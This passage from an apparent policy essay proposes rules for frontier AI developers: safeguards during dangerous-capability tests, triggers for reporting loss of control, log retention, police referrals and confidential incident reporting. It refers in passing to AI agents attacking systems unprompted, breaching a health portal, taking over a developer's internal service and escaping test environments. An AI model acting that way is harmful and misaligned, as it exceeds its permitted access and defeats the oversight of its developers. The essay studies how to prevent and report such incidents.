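If police and attorneys general deal with attacks afterwards, rules for developers are most useful where they apply before an attack. For unprompted attacks, that means covering models that a company is still testing, or that it never plans to sell, as with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A computing threshold can cover these models because it can apply from the day training starts.

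The duties could be fairly specific. A company that switched off a model's safety filters for a hacking test might have to cut the test off from the internet, keep its monitoring running and name someone with authority to stop the test. It wouldn't need permission for each test. Fortune (2026) published an argument for this kind of continuous safety management, on the grounds that it is practically impossible to certify a system in advance because nobody can foresee every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist yet.

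The main objection to putting legal duties on tests is that developers need tests to find out what is dangerous. If each test brings legal risk, they may run fewer tests or choose easier ones, and then release a model whose abilities nobody understands. Companies also test far more often than they train, so the argument that frontier rules affect a company only once or twice a year would not hold for tests. Limiting the duties to tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off would reduce the burden, but some researchers would still lose time on paperwork for tests in which the model was never going to escape.

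### Reporting loss of control

A developer should probably also have to report a serious loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. SB 53 mostly doesn't require a report until there has been an injury or a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That wording might have covered the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased.

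A simpler trigger would be an agent entering a computer its developer had no permission to use, or taking over one of the developer's own systems. Staff could usually tell whether this had happened without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service on July 5 would have met this trigger.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommends that governments begin with a narrow list of reportable harms, because officials in other fields have sometimes received so many reports that they struggled to find the important ones. Reading reports also costs money. The paper cites an estimate that CISA would need billions of dollars over ten years to run its mandatory reporting scheme for cyber incidents.

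An office receiving reports about frontier AI would probably get far fewer at first than the FBI's internet crime centre. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If ten developers each had 100 a year, the office would get 1,000 reports a year, about as many complaints as the FBI's centre receives in nine hours. But the reports would be more technical, and their number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, so legislators should let the office narrow the reporting criteria later.

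A new trigger wouldn't guarantee honest reporting. The California report mentions evidence that people often fail to report adverse vaccine reactions even where the law requires it. Herbosch found that OpenAI had not said whether it told the European AI Office about the breach of Australia's health portal. Victims should be able to file their own reports, so that officials can compare their accounts with the developer's.

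### Keeping logs and calling the police

A police request to preserve records comes too late if the developer has already deleted them. A law could require frontier developers to keep the logs of dangerous tests for, say, two years. This would raise few privacy problems, because the logs mostly record what the company's own agents did.

Customers' chats are more sensitive. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and politics, so several years of stored conversations would be valuable to thieves and governments. Keeping chats for less time would reduce the damage from a theft, but it would also lose evidence of long-running plans. Legislators could require companies to keep only the chats that led them to close an account over suspected violence, hacking or weapons work.

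They could also require companies to refer such cases to the police. Similarly, federal law already requires online services that learn of child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse and preserve the related content for a year, but it doesn't require them to search for it. Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary, because if the government ordered companies to search everybody's messages, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police, who normally need a warrant.

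Even without compulsory searches, referrals could overwhelm investigators. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. Its screening system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. The police would receive about 100,000 referrals, and fewer than one in a thousand would concern someone planning an attack. Officers would question many innocent people, such as novelists and unhappy teenagers.

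Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms before anyone called the police. Their judgement would then matter a great deal, as it did at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A legal standard such as "a credible plan to kill or seriously injure", with no requirement that the attack be imminent, would at least give reviewers at different companies the same test to apply. It would still leave out most hacking and fraud, which developers could continue to report voluntarily where privacy law allows.

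### Who receives the reports

The final version of SB 1047 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, the official most likely to sue over them. That would have given companies good reason to let their lawyers write the reports and to include as little as possible. SB 53 sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, but that office may pass them to the attorney general, so reporting is only weakly separated from enforcement.

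Aviation's confidential reporting scheme, which NASA runs, is a better example for near misses. Ball raises the same problem of trust, arguing that developers will not share sensitive information if they expect a regulator to use it against them, and that competition law may deter them from sharing it directly with each other. He suggests sharing it through a neutral private body, and points to the information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025. An industry group could spread technical lessons quickly, but the public would have little reason to trust it with incidents that embarrass its members.

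Separation also has drawbacks. An office that can't punish anyone may get vague answers, and if it must keep reports from prosecutors, a reckless company could confess early to protect itself. A law could avoid the second problem by protecting the report but not the facts in it. An attorney general couldn't use the company's own report as evidence, but could still subpoena the original logs and question staff. The protection should also end once an agent has harmed an outsider, since the victim may want to sue.

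The receiving office should also share some of what it learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends sharing reports with agencies that have expertise in the danger involved. CISA, for example, would need to know quickly about a new method of escaping from a test environment, but might not need to know which employee dismissed the alert. The office could pass on the technical details within hours and leave out the names.

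### Leaving some attacks to police and defenders

No rule for domestic developers will reach a gang that has already downloaded a foreign model, wherever the computing threshold is set. Investigators have to find the gang, and hospitals, banks and utilities have to keep their software up to date and their backups offline. This work was already demanding before criminals had agents as capable as OpenAI's: in 2025 the FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints and identified 63 new variants.

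The number of such models may grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many small computing clusters that no government monitors. It suggests limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for suspicious data transfers. These measures would be intrusive, and a skilled developer might evade them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that controlling who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They think such controls would probably fail without close cooperation between governments, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

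Model-based and entity-based rules can still be useful for open-weight and stolen models, because every such model was once under its developer's control. The rules can require a domestic developer to test a model before publishing its weights and to guard any weights it doesn't publish. They can't undo a release, so nearly all of the rules' value for open-weight models comes before publication.

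Rules for domestic developers can also help defenders prepare for models the rules don't cover. Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, one that costs $100 million to build now would cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. If tests show a regulator that a frontier developer's newest model can break into a common type of water pump controller, utilities might have a year or two to replace the controllers before a gang can do the same with its own model.
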